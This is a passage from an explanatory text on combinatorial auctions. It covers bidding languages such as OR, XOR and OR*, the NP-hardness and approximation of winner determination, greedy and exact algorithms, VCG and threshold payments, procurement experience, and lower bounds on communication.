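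XOR-of-ORs does badly in other cases. Suppose a bidder will pay 1 per item for up to K items and nothing for additional items. OR-of-XORs can express this with K groups of m bids, but Nisan proves that for some K, XOR-of-ORs needs an exponentially long bid. A seller who offers only one of the two combinations will therefore make some bidders report much more than they would need to with the other.

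### OR bids with dummy items

Nisan's preferred language, OR*, avoids the choice. It accepts only OR bids but lets bidders add dummy items to them. A dummy item exists only in the auction software, is worth nothing, and is available to a single bidder. The traveller bids $100 on the early seat plus dummy item d, and $100 on the late seat plus d. There is only one d, so only one of the two bids can win.

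Any report that combines OR and XOR, however deeply nested, has an OR* version with the same number of atomic bids, s, and at most s² dummy items. The company that can use only one band still makes twenty bids, with one dummy item for each of the 100 pairs of bids on different bands. Nisan suggests letting bidders mark which bids exclude each other and having the software add the dummy items, so that bidders need not see them.

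For twenty items, the number of atomic bids needed is as follows.

| Valuation | OR | XOR | OR-of-XORs | XOR-of-ORs | OR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item worth 1, values add up | 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Any one item worth 1, further items nothing | impossible | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Items in two bands of ten, only one band usable | impossible | 2,046 | 2,046 | 20 | 20 |
| Any ten or more items worth 1, fewer worth nothing | impossible | 184,756 | 184,756 | 184,756 | 184,756 |

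None of the five languages can concisely express the valuation in the last row, which Nisan calls the majority valuation. A bid on fewer than ten items can't offer a positive price, because it would assign value to a bundle that is worthless to the bidder. Each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly ten items therefore needs its own bid, and dummy items don't help. The valuation takes one short sentence to describe in English, but these languages have no way to express "any ten".

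### Logical bids

Bids can be shorter still in a language with more ways to combine items. The languages above use OR and XOR to connect bids. In *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, Boutilier and Hoos also let bidders connect the items themselves with "and" and "or", and attach a price to any part of the resulting formula. In one of their examples, a shipper needs either two standard containers or one oversized container. Carrying the shipment is worth 50 to her, and the convenience of the oversized container is worth another 5. She writes the formula "(container 1 and container 2) or oversized container", and puts a price of 50 on the whole formula and 5 on the oversized container. Her offer for a bundle is the sum of the prices on the parts that the bundle satisfies. Bidders can still use XOR, in which case only the more valuable side counts.

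A bidder that does not care which of two items it gets can join them with "or" and submit far fewer bids. If it wants one item from each of four pairs, a single formula with eight items replaces sixteen bids on separate bundles. With ten pairs, a formula with twenty items replaces 1,024 bids.

The language can also express the value of an item that makes several others useful. Suppose a factory wants a machine and four raw materials, which are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 but only if it has the machine. It can write "(machine and material 1, price 1) or (machine and material 2, price 2)" and so on for all four materials. If it wins everything, all four terms are satisfied and it offers 10. With OR bids, the machine can be part of only one winning bid, so the factory would have to bid separately on the machine together with every possible set of materials, which takes fifteen bids. Twenty materials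 would take more than a million OR bids but only twenty terms in the formula.

Boutilier and Hoos show that their language can express any valuation, and that a bid written in it is never longer than the OR, XOR or OR* version. In a later paper, *Solving Concisely Expressed Combinatorial Auction Problems*, Boutilier adds an operator for "at least k of these", which deals with the majority valuation. But he admits that it was hard to say whether the language suited real bidders' valuations, because so few combinatorial auctions had taken place.

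Other formats are less general but have a fixed length. In a matrix bid, the bidder ranks the items and states what each would be worth as the highest-ranked item the bidder wins, as the second-highest, and so on. The item ranked first can only be the highest, the item ranked second can be the highest or second-highest, and so on, so a bid on m items contains m(m + 1)/2 numbers, or 210 for twenty items. A single matrix bid can express additive valuations and some valuations with substitutes or complements, but for many others the bidder has to combine several matrix bids.

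Nisan describes the choice of bidding language as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity. A short report is of little use if bidders cannot write it or the auctioneer cannot process it. As an extreme case, he considers letting each bidder submit a computer program that calculates its values, which would shorten the report for any valuation that a short, fast program can compute. But he sees no hope of an algorithm that could find a reasonable allocation from such reports. Even plain OR bids take some work to interpret, because a bidder's offer for a large bundle is the highest total of any set of non-overlapping bids inside it.

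### Why no language is short for every valuation

Each new language makes some valuations shorter to describe, but a simple counting argument shows that no language can do so for all of them, even if every bundle is worth either 0 or 1.

Suppose the number of items m is even. Let every bundle with fewer than m/2 items be worth 0, and every bundle with more than m/2 items be worth 1. Each bundle with exactly m/2 items can independently be worth 0 or 1. All of these valuations satisfy free disposal, because no bundle contains a different bundle of the same size. There are C(m, m/2) ways to choose half of the items, and each of these bundles has two possible values, so there are 2 raised to the power C(m, m/2) such valuations.

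Four items form six pairs, which give 2⁶ = 64 valuations. A language must use a different message for each, or the auctioneer could not tell them apart. But there are only 63 messages of five bits or fewer (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, counting the empty message), so at least one valuation needs a message of at least six bits. By the same reasoning, with m items some valuation needs at least C(m, m/2) bits in any language.

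| Items (m) | Bits needed, C(m, m/2) | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | less than 1 byte |
| 10 | 252 | 32 bytes |
| 20 | 184,756 | 23 kilobytes |
| 30 | 155,117,520 | 19 megabytes |
| 40 | 137,846,528,820 | 17 gigabytes |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the valuations in this family have a description at least eleven bits shorter than the figure in the table. This holds for every possible language, including English and computer programs. A new language can change which valuations have short descriptions, but it cannot give every valuation a short one.

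At twenty items, the bound is only 23 kilobytes, which any computer can send in an instant. Sending the report becomes impractical only in larger auctions, though a person would struggle to write one in much smaller auctions. Real valuations also have structure, because they come from networks, delivery routes and factories, which a bidder can often describe briefly. The argument covers only complete reports, and an auctioneer might manage with less information. Determining whether any procedure can avoid the problem requires a different proof.

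### One-shot package bidding in procurement

Companies and governments that buy from many suppliers have had the most success with one-shot bids on bundles. Each supplier reports the prices at which it would supply the bundles.

Industrial buyers have used rich bidding languages. CombineNet, a company founded by the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, let suppliers describe discounts and conditions in their offers and let the buyer describe constraints, such as a limit on the number of suppliers. Software then searched for the best allocation. *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble* reports that the consumer-goods company bought more than $3 billion of supplies this way in the two and a half years to March 2005. The recommended allocations saved $294.8 million, or 9.6%. According to its founders, the approach later handled more than $40 billion of purchases for various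 buyers and saved them more than $5 billion.

Discount rules can make reports much shorter. If a supplier quotes a price for each of twenty items and offers 10% off any order of ten or more, those twenty prices and one rule set a price for all 1,048,575 bundles, 616,666 of which get the discount. Such rules are even more useful when the buyer wants many units of each item. A buyer who might order anything from zero to ten units of each of five items has 161,050 possible orders. *Compact bidding languages and supplier selection for markets with economies of scale* (2011) argues that suppliers in such markets cannot list enough separate bids for the buyer to find the efficient allocation, even with few items.

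Public buyers have used simpler bidding languages. London has about 800 bus routes, and its transport authority invites sealed bids on a few of them at a time. A company can bid on groups of routes as well as single ones, which matters because several routes can share one hub for storing and maintaining buses (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom, 2014, *Ascending prices and package bidding*). Small batches keep the reports manageable, since four routes form only fifteen bundles and a company can price them all. But no bid can combine routes from different batches.

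Chile's school-meals agency introduced combinatorial auctions for catering contracts in 1999. It divided the country into territories, and caterers offered prices for sets of them, because a firm that serves neighbouring territories can share kitchens, warehouses and transport between them. Later auctions offered about thirty territories, and a single firm might submit hundreds or thousands of bids. The auction's designers at the University of Chile estimated savings of about $40 million a year, enough to feed 300,000 children.

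Bidders sometimes submit few package bids even when an auction allows them. Helsinki auctioned 64 bus contracts between 1997 and 2005, and only about 9% of the bids were for more than one contract. Combinatorial bidding there ended in 2010, when a larger regional authority took over the auctions.

These buyers used pay-as-bid rules rather than VCG, so winning suppliers received the prices they had asked for. This makes the successes weaker evidence for full revelation than they first appear. Under pay-as-bid rules, unlike VCG, a supplier has reason to add a profit margin to its costs and to bid only on the bundles it hopes to win. It may also raise its prices for single items so that they do not compete with its own offer for a larger bundle. The reported savings show that buyers paid less than they had expected, but not that the contracts went to the suppliers with the lowest costs, because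 suppliers keep their costs private.

### How many bundles do people bid on?

Laboratory experimenters assign bidders' values, so they can calculate how much welfare an auction loses. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, tested three auction formats that governments had used or considered for spectrum. All three ran over several rounds, which gave bidders more guidance than a sealed-bid auction would. Even so, most bidders picked a few bundles early and ignored the rest. This selection caused more inefficiency than either the auction rules or the bidders' strategies.

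Bidders might leave out a bundle because they considered and rejected it, or because they never looked at it. The researchers could tell the difference because they recorded which bundles participants evaluated as well as those they bid on. In a book chapter of the same title, Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2017) identify the number of bundles people evaluate as the biggest barrier to full efficiency.

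If bidders look at only a few bundles, a seller may lose little by allowing only a few. One of the three formats was hierarchical package bidding, which *Hierarchical Package Bidding* describes as the first combinatorial format the FCC used to sell spectrum. The seller arranges the licences in a hierarchy, such as cities within regions within the country, and accepts OR bids only on those groups. If every group splits into two, a hierarchy of twenty licences has 39 bundles. In the 2012 experiments, this format was about as efficient as one that accepted bids on any bundle, even for some values that were hard to fit into a hierarchy. The freer format had advantages when the seller's groups matched the bidders' needs poorly.

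A few bids can be enough for an efficient outcome if they are on the right bundles. Kagel, Lien and Milgrom prove in *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* that an auction is efficient if bidders bid aggressively on certain relevant bundles and losing bidders bid up to their limits. But bidders may not be able to find the relevant bundles, since 18 licences can be combined into 262,143 different bundles.

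Kagel and colleagues' 2014 experiments had at most six items, and so at most 63 bundles. One "local" bidder wanted only items A, B and C, another wanted only D, E and F, and a "global" bidder wanted all six. Each bidder also had a fixed shipping cost, so the shipping cost per item fell as they won more items. Participants rarely bid seriously on more than a handful of bundles, and their choice of bundles depended partly on whether they were called local or global. Global bidders tended to bid on all six items and local bidders on their three, even when prices made other bundles more profitable.

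This habit helped when the efficient allocation gave all the items to the global bidder or divided them between the two local bidders. Package bidding was then efficient more often than a simulation of bidders guided only by prices had predicted. When the efficient allocation split the items between the global bidder and a local one, the results were typically inefficient. The misleading titles did much less harm in an item-by-item auction, because a bidder who pursued all six items was automatically bidding on every smaller bundle too.

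The most direct test of long and short reports comes from Bichler, Goeree and colleagues, in *Spectrum Auction Design*. Four participants competed for 24 licences, six in each of four bands. Licences within a band were identical, so a bidder could choose zero to six from each band, for a total of 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 non-empty bundles. Licences were complements within a band but not across bands. For instance, if one licence was worth 100, two in the same band were worth 320 and four were worth 550.

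Some groups could make XOR bids on any of the 2,400 bundles. Others used a compact OR-of-XORs language with twelve possible bids, for two, four or six licences in each band. At most one bid per band could win, but a bidder could win in several bands. The researchers tested each language under a pay-as-bid rule and under a core-selecting rule. The results for the sealed-bid auctions follow, with welfare and revenue as percentages of the maximum possible welfare.

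| Language | Payment rule | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, 12 bids | Pay-as-bid | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Compact, 12 bids | Core-selecting | 97.2% | 77.3% |
| XOR, 2,400 bundles | Pay-as-bid | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| XOR, 2,400 bundles | Core-selecting | 91.8% | 65.5% |

Participants who could bid on all 2,400 bundles bid on only 2.42% of them, or about 58. The auctioneer treated the bundles they left out as worthless to them, so the bids it received often could not be combined into a good allocation. Some licences went unsold, which never happened with the compact language. Across all the formats, including some with several rounds, the XOR language lowered welfare by about 7 percentage points, while the payment rule had no significant effect on welfare. Missing bids reduced revenue most under the core-selecting rule, where losing bids help determine what the winners pay.

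The experiment favoured the compact language, because the researchers knew that there were no complements between bands and designed the language accordingly. If there had been, a bidder who needed licences in two bands could have won them in only one, as in the exposure problem. Bichler and colleagues therefore do not recommend one language for every auction. Their results also offer little support for package bidding itself, since an item-by-item auction over several rounds achieved the highest welfare, at 98.5%. The researchers warn against generalising from this, because stronger complements could make exposure a much larger problem.

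The experiment was easier than a real auction in one respect, because participants did not have to work out their values. They had a spreadsheet that listed the available bundles with their values, and they could sort it by size or value. With 20 to 25 minutes for each auction, they still left out almost 98% of the bundles. A phone company has months to prepare and can hire advisers, but someone has to work out its values first.

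Bidding languages do little to help bidders work out their valuations. Conen and Sandholm point out that compact languages can reduce communication when a valuation has a suitable structure, but that bidders still have to determine the whole valuation. The factory that wants a machine and four materials can report its values in four terms instead of fifteen bids. But it must first know what each material is worth to it, and that no two of them are worth more or less together than apart. If it already knows from experience that the materials don't affect each other's value, four calculations are enough. Otherwise it has to examine the combinations, however short its final report is.

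## How hard is it to choose the winning bids?

After collecting the bids, the auctioneer must find the compatible set of bids with the highest total value. This step is called winner determination. Each extra bid doubles the number of sets to consider, so six bids form 64 sets and sixty form more than a billion billion. In *The Winner Determination Problem*, Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm consider it hopeless to check every set when there are more than about thirty bids.

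### Winner determination as an integer programme

Suppose four items are for sale and six bidders make one bid each.

| Bid | Bundle | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 10 |
| 2 | CD | 9 |
| 3 | BC | 11 |
| 4 | A | 4 |
| 5 | D | 3 |
| 6 | ABCD | 15 |

Let x₁ be 1 if the auctioneer accepts bid 1 and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the other bids. The auctioneer wants to maximise

10x₁ + 9x₂ + 11x₃ + 4x₄ + 3x₅ + 15x₆

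without selling any item twice, which gives one constraint per item:

- A: x₁ + x₄ + x₆ ≤ 1
- B: x₁ + x₃ + x₆ ≤ 1
- C: x₂ + x₃ + x₆ ≤ 1
- D: x₂ + x₅ + x₆ ≤ 1

Only bids 1, 3 and 6 include B, so at most one of them can win. If bid 6 wins, no other bid can, and the total is 15. If bid 3 wins, bids 4 and 5 can take A and D, for a total of 11 + 4 + 3 = 18. If bid 1 wins, the best use of C and D is bid 2, for a total of 10 + 9 = 19. If B goes unsold, the highest total is 13, from bids 2 and 4. The auctioneer therefore accepts bids 1 and 2.

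This formulation suits OR bids. For XOR bids, the auctioneer adds one constraint per bidder, requiring the variables for that bidder's bids to add up to at most 1.

The difficulty comes from the requirement that every x be 0 or 1. If the auctioneer could accept fractions of OR bids, linear programming would find the best combination quickly, even in large auctions. But that combination may not help the auctioneer choose among whole bids. Suppose three bidders each offer 10 for a different pair of items: AB, BC and AC. Accepting half of each bid would use every item exactly once and raise 15. But any two bids share an item, so only one whole bid can win, which raises 10.

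### Why winner determination is NP-complete

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. With 100 bids, an algorithm that takes k² steps for k bids needs 10,000 steps, while one that checks all 2^k sets of bids needs about 10^30.

The theory deals with yes-or-no questions, such as whether some allocation of the four items is worth at least 19. Finding such an allocation takes some work, but anyone who sees bids 1 and 2 can easily check that they total 19 and do not overlap. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A question in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every other question in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe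 that none exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

Rothkopf and colleagues showed that winner determination is NP-complete, using set packing, a known NP-complete problem. Set packing is the problem of deciding whether a given collection of sets contains K sets that do not overlap. Endriss describes in lecture slides how to turn any such problem into an auction. Each element becomes an item for sale, and each set becomes a bidder who offers 1 for exactly the items in that set. Bids can win together only if they share no items, so some allocation is worth at least K if and only if the collection contains K sets that do not overlap. Because the conversion takes very little time, a polynomial-time algorithm for winner determination would also solve set packing, and therefore every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

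In the converted auctions, each bidder makes a single bid at a price of 1, so the problem is hard even when bidders have simple preferences. According to Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm, winner determination stays NP-complete even if every bid also covers exactly three items and every item appears in exactly two bids. The proof shows that some auctions are hard for any known algorithm, but not that typical ones are.

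### How close to the best allocation can a fast algorithm get?

Even a nearly optimal allocation is hard to find. For any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an allocation within a factor of m^(1/2−ε) of the best unless NP = ZPP. ZPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm can always answer correctly, with an average running time that is polynomial. Few researchers expect ZPP to equal NP, but nobody has proved that they differ.

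The result follows from a theorem about networks of points and lines. Johan Håstad proved that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate to within a factor of l^(1−ε) the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, where l is the number of points in the network. Swapping joined and unjoined pairs gives the same result for the largest group in which no two points are joined.

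This becomes an auction if each line is an item and each point is a bidder who offers 1 for all the lines that touch it. Two bids conflict exactly when a line joins their points, so the best allocation corresponds to the largest group of points in which no two are joined. A network with l points has at most l(l − 1)/2 lines, so the number of items, m, is less than l². An m^(1/2−ε)-approximation for the auction would therefore approximate the largest group within a factor of l^(1−2ε), which Håstad's theorem rules out.

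A fast algorithm can therefore guarantee at most about 1/√m of the maximum welfare across all auctions, where m is the number of items. With 100 items, that is about a tenth of the maximum.

### The greedy algorithm

A simple algorithm from Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham's *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* achieves this guarantee. It scores each bid by dividing its price by the square root of the number of items in it. The auctioneer then goes through the bids from highest score to lowest and accepts each one that does not conflict with a bid already accepted.

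| Bid | Bundle | Price | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | BC | 11 | 7.78 | accept |
| 6 | ABCD | 15 | 7.50 | reject |
| 1 | AB | 10 | 7.07 | reject |
| 2 | CD | 9 | 6.36 | reject |
| 4 | A | 4 | 4.00 | accept |
| 5 | D | 3 | 3.00 | accept |

The result is worth 18, one less than the maximum, because accepting bid 3 first blocks both bids in the best allocation.

The square root is a compromise between two worse rules. Suppose there are 100 items. If the auctioneer ranked bids by price alone, a bid of 1.01 for all the items would beat 100 separate bids of 1, and welfare would be 1.01 instead of 100. If it ranked them by price per item, a bid of 1.01 for one item would beat a bid of 100 for everything, with the same loss. Under the square-root rule, a bid for everything needs a price above 10 to beat the 100 separate bids of 1, so welfare is at least a tenth of the maximum.

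To prove this in general, we assign each bid in the best allocation to a bid that the greedy algorithm accepts. Bid i has price vᵢ and contains sᵢ items. If the algorithm accepts bid i, we assign it to itself. If not, the algorithm accepted some earlier bid j that shares an item with bid i and has at least as high a score, so we assign bid i to bid j.

Each bid i assigned to a given greedy winner j has vᵢ/√sᵢ at most vⱼ/√sⱼ, so its price vᵢ is at most (vⱼ/√sⱼ)·√sᵢ. These bids belong to a single allocation, so they do not overlap and contain at most m items in total. Each also contains a different item of j's bundle, so there are at most sⱼ of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their √sᵢ is at most √sⱼ·√m, so their total price is at most √m·vⱼ. Summing over all the greedy winners shows that the best allocation is worth at most √m times the greedy one.

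Greedy algorithms usually do much better than their guarantees. Kang (2026) tested the version that ranks bids by price alone in *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*. On 50 auctions without special structure, it fell about 1% short of the maximum on average. On auctions built to make it perform badly, with a few large bids blocking many smaller ones, it fell 4% to 59% short. An auctioneer who knows little about the bids in advance cannot tell which kind of auction to expect.

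### Exact algorithms

When there are few items, the auctioneer can find the best allocation by dynamic programming, which solves small problems first and combines the answers. Rothkopf and colleagues proposed a version for OR bids. For each bundle S, the auctioneer computes w(S), the most it can raise by selling only items in S. This is either the highest bid on S itself or the best total from splitting S into two parts, whose values the auctioneer has already computed. In the example, w(AB) is 10 and w(CD) is 9. Splitting ABCD into AB and CD gives 19, which is more than the bid of 15 for all four items and more than any other split, so w(ABCD) is 19.

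The number of steps is proportional to 3^m, since each item can be in one part of S, in the other part, or outside S. At a billion steps per second, twenty items take 3.5 seconds, thirty take more than two days, and forty take 385 years. The number of bids hardly affects the running time. Sandholm and Suri, in *Improved Algorithms for Optimal Winner Determination in Combinatorial Auctions and Generalizations*, point out that this is also a weakness, because the method takes at least 2^m steps even if there are only a few bids.

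Branch and bound searches over the bids instead. It picks a bid, creates one branch where the bid is accepted and another where it is rejected, and repeats this within each branch. To avoid exploring every combination, it calculates an upper bound on the value a branch could achieve and abandons the branch if that bound is no higher than the value of the best allocation found so far.

To compute a simple bound, the auctioneer divides each bid's price evenly among its items. For each unsold item, the auctioneer takes the highest price per item among the bids that could still win it, then adds these up. In the example, the bound at the start is 5 + 5.5 + 5.5 + 4.5 = 20.5. If the auctioneer accepts bid 3, only bids 4 and 5 remain possible, and the total is 18. If the auctioneer rejects bid 3, the bound for the remaining bids is 5 + 5 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 19, which is more than 18, so the branch is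 worth exploring. Accepting bids 1 and 2 gives 19, which equals the bound, so the search ends after only two complete allocations.

Sandholm and Suri improved this kind of search by steering it towards branches where the remaining problem is easy. CABOB, a later algorithm by Sandholm, Suri and colleagues (*CABOB*, 2005), also splits the remaining bids into groups that have no items in common and solves each group separately. For two groups of twenty bids, this reduces the number of possible sets of bids from about a trillion to about two million. In the researchers' tests, CABOB was often faster than CPLEX 8.0, a leading commercial solver at the time, and seldom much slower.

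Auctioneers can also give the integer programme to a general-purpose solver such as CPLEX or Gurobi. These solvers use branch and bound too, but get their bounds from the version of the problem that allows fractions of bids. In the example, this bound is 19 from the start. If A is priced at 4, B at 6, C at 5 and D at 4, no bid exceeds the total price of its items, so no allocation can be worth more than the sum of the prices, 19.

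Kang reports how long Gurobi 9.5 took to find the best allocation for artificial bids from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a standard generator of test auctions.

| Items | Bids | Time to best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.1 to 0.7 seconds |
| 256 | 1,000 | 1.0 seconds |
| 512 | 2,000 | 4.5 seconds |

A VCG auction takes longer, because the auctioneer must also find the best allocation with each winner removed in turn, which adds up to n further optimisations. The example has two winners, so the auctioneer solves three problems. Without bidder 1, the best total is 18, so bidder 1 pays 18 − 9 = 9. Without bidder 2, the best total is also 18, so bidder 2 pays 18 − 10 = 8.

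Prasad and colleagues used Gurobi 12.0.1 to calculate VCG prices for CATS auctions with 64 or 128 items, and timed the calculations. With 250 or 500 bids, the geometric mean time was 2.7 seconds, but the slowest auction took ten minutes. When they included auctions with 1,000 bids, the slowest took almost five and a half hours. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Five hours is too long for an auctioneer who has to announce provisional winners every few minutes, though not for a government that sells spectrum once a decade.

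### Kinds of bids that make the problem easy

A seller can avoid the risk of a slow search by accepting bids only on certain bundles. Rothkopf and colleagues identified several such limits that guarantee a fast solution for OR bids.

Bundles are nested if, whenever two of them overlap, one contains the other, as in hierarchical package bidding. All the bids in the example except bid 3 are nested. To solve the auction without bid 3, the auctioneer starts with the smallest bundles and works upwards, making no more than one comparison per bundle. For AB, the bid of 10 beats the 4 offered for A alone. For CD, the bid of 9 beats the 3 offered for D alone. These two bids total 19, which beats the bid of 15 for everything.

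Another option is to put the items in a line and accept bids only on intervals, meaning sets of neighbouring items. This suits adjacent frequencies or plots along a road. All six bids in the example are intervals, and the auctioneer can solve it by moving along the line from A to D. It can get at most 4 for A, 10 for A and B, and 4 + 11 = 15 for A to C. The most it can get for all four items is 10 + 9 = 19, by selling C and D together. Selling D separately would bring in 15 + 3 = 18, and accepting bid 6 or leaving D unsold would bring in only 15.

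A change in the bidding language can make the problem hard again.

| Permitted bundles | OR bids | XOR bids |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | easy | easy |
| At most two items | easy | NP-complete |
| At most three items | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Intervals | easy | NP-complete |

Choosing the winning bids is NP-complete when bidders submit XOR bids on intervals, even if each bidder makes only three bids. The algorithm that moves along the line no longer works, because the auctioneer has to remember which bidders have already won something.

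Choosing the winning bids can also be easier when bidders' preferences are simple. If the m items are identical and each additional one is worth less to a bidder than the last, the auctioneer can list every bidder's value for each successive item and accept the m highest.

Restricting the bundles that bidders can bid on can bring back the exposure problem. If twenty items are arranged in a line and bids are allowed only on intervals, there are only 210 possible bundles, but a bidder who wants just the first and last items must bid on them separately and risks winning only one. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm therefore advise sellers to base any restriction on what bidders actually value.

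### Why approximation undermines the VCG auction

An auctioneer who cannot find the best allocation in time might use the greedy algorithm instead. If the auctioneer still calculates payments with the usual VCG formula, a bidder may gain by lying. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy under that formula only because the auctioneer picks the best allocation for the reported values.

Suppose the bids in the example are the bidders' true values. Under the greedy algorithm, bidder 1 loses and has a utility of zero. If it claims that AB is worth 12 instead of 10, its score rises to 8.49, the highest. The algorithm then accepts bids 1 and 2, so the other bidders get a value of 9. Without bidder 1, they would have got 18. The formula charges bidder 1 the difference, 18 − 9 = 9, for a bundle worth 10 to it, so lying raises its utility from zero to 1.

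In this case the lie also raises welfare from 18 to 19, but the formula can harm honest bidders. In an example adapted from Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, Red bids 10 for A, Green bids 14 for AB and Blue bids 2 for B. The scores are 10, 9.90 and 2, so Red and Blue win. Without Red, the greedy algorithm would give both items to Green, for a value of 14. With Red, the other bidders' winning bids total only 2. Red therefore pays 14 − 2 = 12 for an item worth 10 to it, a loss of 2. If Red had bid 9, it would have lost the auction and paid nothing.

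Stopping an exact search early can also distort payments, since each payment is the difference between two large totals. Suppose the other bidders get a total value of 950 when one winner takes part and could get 990 without it, so the winner should pay 40. If the solver stops at 980 instead of 990, an error of about 1%, the payment falls to 30.

Some approximate algorithms do work with VCG payments. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) calls an algorithm maximal in range if it always picks the best allocation from a list fixed before the bids arrive. VCG payments then make honesty a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the ordinary VCG auction, but with fewer allocations to choose from. For example, an algorithm can give every item to the bidder with the highest value for the complete set, which with VCG payments is a second-price auction for that set.

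*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) proves that these are almost the only approximate algorithms for which VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy in combinatorial auctions. The greedy algorithm is not one of them, because when everyone is honest, it chooses an allocation worth less than another it can choose. That better allocation gives AB to bidder 1 and CD to bidder 2, and the algorithm chooses it when bidder 1 claims a value of 12.

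### Threshold payments

Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham keep the greedy algorithm but change the payments. Each winner pays its threshold, the lowest price it could have bid and still won. Losers pay nothing.

In the six-bid example, bid 3 wins as long as its score is above bid 6's score of 7.50. Bid 3 covers two items, so its threshold is 7.50 × √2 = 10.61. Bidder 3 pays that amount for a bundle worth 11 to it. Bidders 4 and 5 pay nothing, because bid 3 blocks every rival bid for A or D. Bidder 1 can no longer gain by claiming a value of 12. It must bid more than 11 to beat bid 3's score, so it would pay 11 for a bundle worth 10 to it and lose 1. In the example with Red, Green and Blue, Red pays 14/√2 = 9.90 instead of 12, which leaves it a small profit.

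The rule makes honesty a dominant strategy if every bidder wants only one bundle. A bidder's threshold for its bundle depends only on the other bids. A bidder whose value is above the threshold wins by bidding honestly and pays less than that value. A bidder whose value is below the threshold could win only by paying more than the bundle is worth to it. Lying about the bundle does not help either, because adding items lowers the bid's score and can only raise the threshold, while leaving out a needed item makes the bundle worthless to the bidder.

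Some real bidders come close to this description. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham cite an auction of timber-harvesting rights in New Zealand, where a bidder typically wanted all the sites in one area.

The approach fails when a bidder wants two different bundles. Suppose Red bids 10 for A, while Green values B at less than 10 and AB at more than B. The greedy algorithm gives Green AB if Green bids more than 10 × √2 = 14.14 for it, and only B otherwise. To keep Green honest, the extra charge for getting AB instead of B must equal the extra value of AB at the point where the algorithm switches. That charge is 13.14 if B is worth 1 to Green and 5.14 if B is worth 9. But the charge cannot depend on Green's reported value for B, or Green would report whatever value made the charge lowest. So no payment rule can make honesty a dominant strategy for Green under the greedy algorithm.

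### Computing and reporting are separate burdens

NP-completeness describes how the work of choosing winners grows with the bids the auctioneer has received. It doesn't measure how many bids there are or how much effort went into them. Endriss notes that the number of bids may itself be exponential in the number of items.

Full reports can make winner determination easy by this measure. With ten bidders and twenty items, the auctioneer can find the best allocation by dynamic programming, adding one bidder at a time, in about ten times 3^20 steps. That takes 35 seconds at a billion steps per second, while each bidder would need twelve days to report its values at one per second. With m items, the number of steps grows as 3^m, which is about the 1.6th power of the 2^m values in each report, so the running time is polynomial in the length of the reports. Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm conclude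 that when there are very many bids relative to items, the bottleneck is making and receiving the bids rather than choosing among them.

Short reports, however, can leave the auctioneer with a hard problem. Suppose bidder 1 values four items at 3, 5, 8 and 9, with no complements or substitutes. Bidder 2 values each item at twice as much, but no bundle at more than 24. The two reports contain only nine numbers. Giving bidder 1 everything yields a welfare of 25. Moving an item to bidder 2 raises welfare by the item's value to bidder 1, until bidder 2 reaches its limit. Welfare can therefore reach at most 25 + 12 = 37, and only if bidder 2 gets items worth exactly 12 to bidder 1, such as those worth 3 and 9. In general, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target is NP-complete, so the auctioneer's problem is hard even with two bidders and short reports.

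## How much communication does an efficient allocation need?

In a sealed-bid auction, bidders report every value because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. An auction with several rounds could adapt its questions to earlier answers and skip bundles that no longer have a chance of winning. By the early 2000s, designers had proposed many auctions of this kind. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) proved that no such auction can guarantee an efficient allocation with much less communication than full reports if bidders may have any valuation.

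### Honest bidders and an oracle

The model assumes that bidders answer honestly, that messages can go back and forth over any number of rounds, and that everyone can compute anything instantly. It measures only communication, as the number of bits or real numbers that bidders send in the worst case. These assumptions make the auctioneer's task as easy as possible, so a real auction, which has limited computing power and must give bidders a reason to be honest, needs at least as much communication.

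Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, illustrates the model with one item and two bidders, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values takes four bits, two per bidder, but two bits in total are enough to allocate the item efficiently. Bidder 1 says whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and bidder 2 then names the winner. After "low", bidder 2 takes the item unless its value is 0. After "high", it takes the item only if its value is 3. In both cases, the item goes to a bidder with the highest value.

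Proving that no procedure can use fewer than two bits seems to require checking every possible sequence of questions. Nisan and Segal avoid this by studying an easier task. An oracle who knows all the valuations has to convince an outsider who knows none of them that a certain allocation is efficient. The oracle announces a message, and each bidder accepts or rejects it based only on its own valuation. If every bidder accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that the allocation is efficient.

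The oracle can imitate any auction by announcing its full transcript. Each bidder checks whether the messages attributed to it are the ones it would have sent. If all the bidders confirm their messages, the transcript is genuine, and if the auction always finds an efficient allocation, the transcript gives one. The oracle therefore never needs more bits than such an auction, so any lower bound for the oracle also holds for the auction, regardless of the number of rounds.

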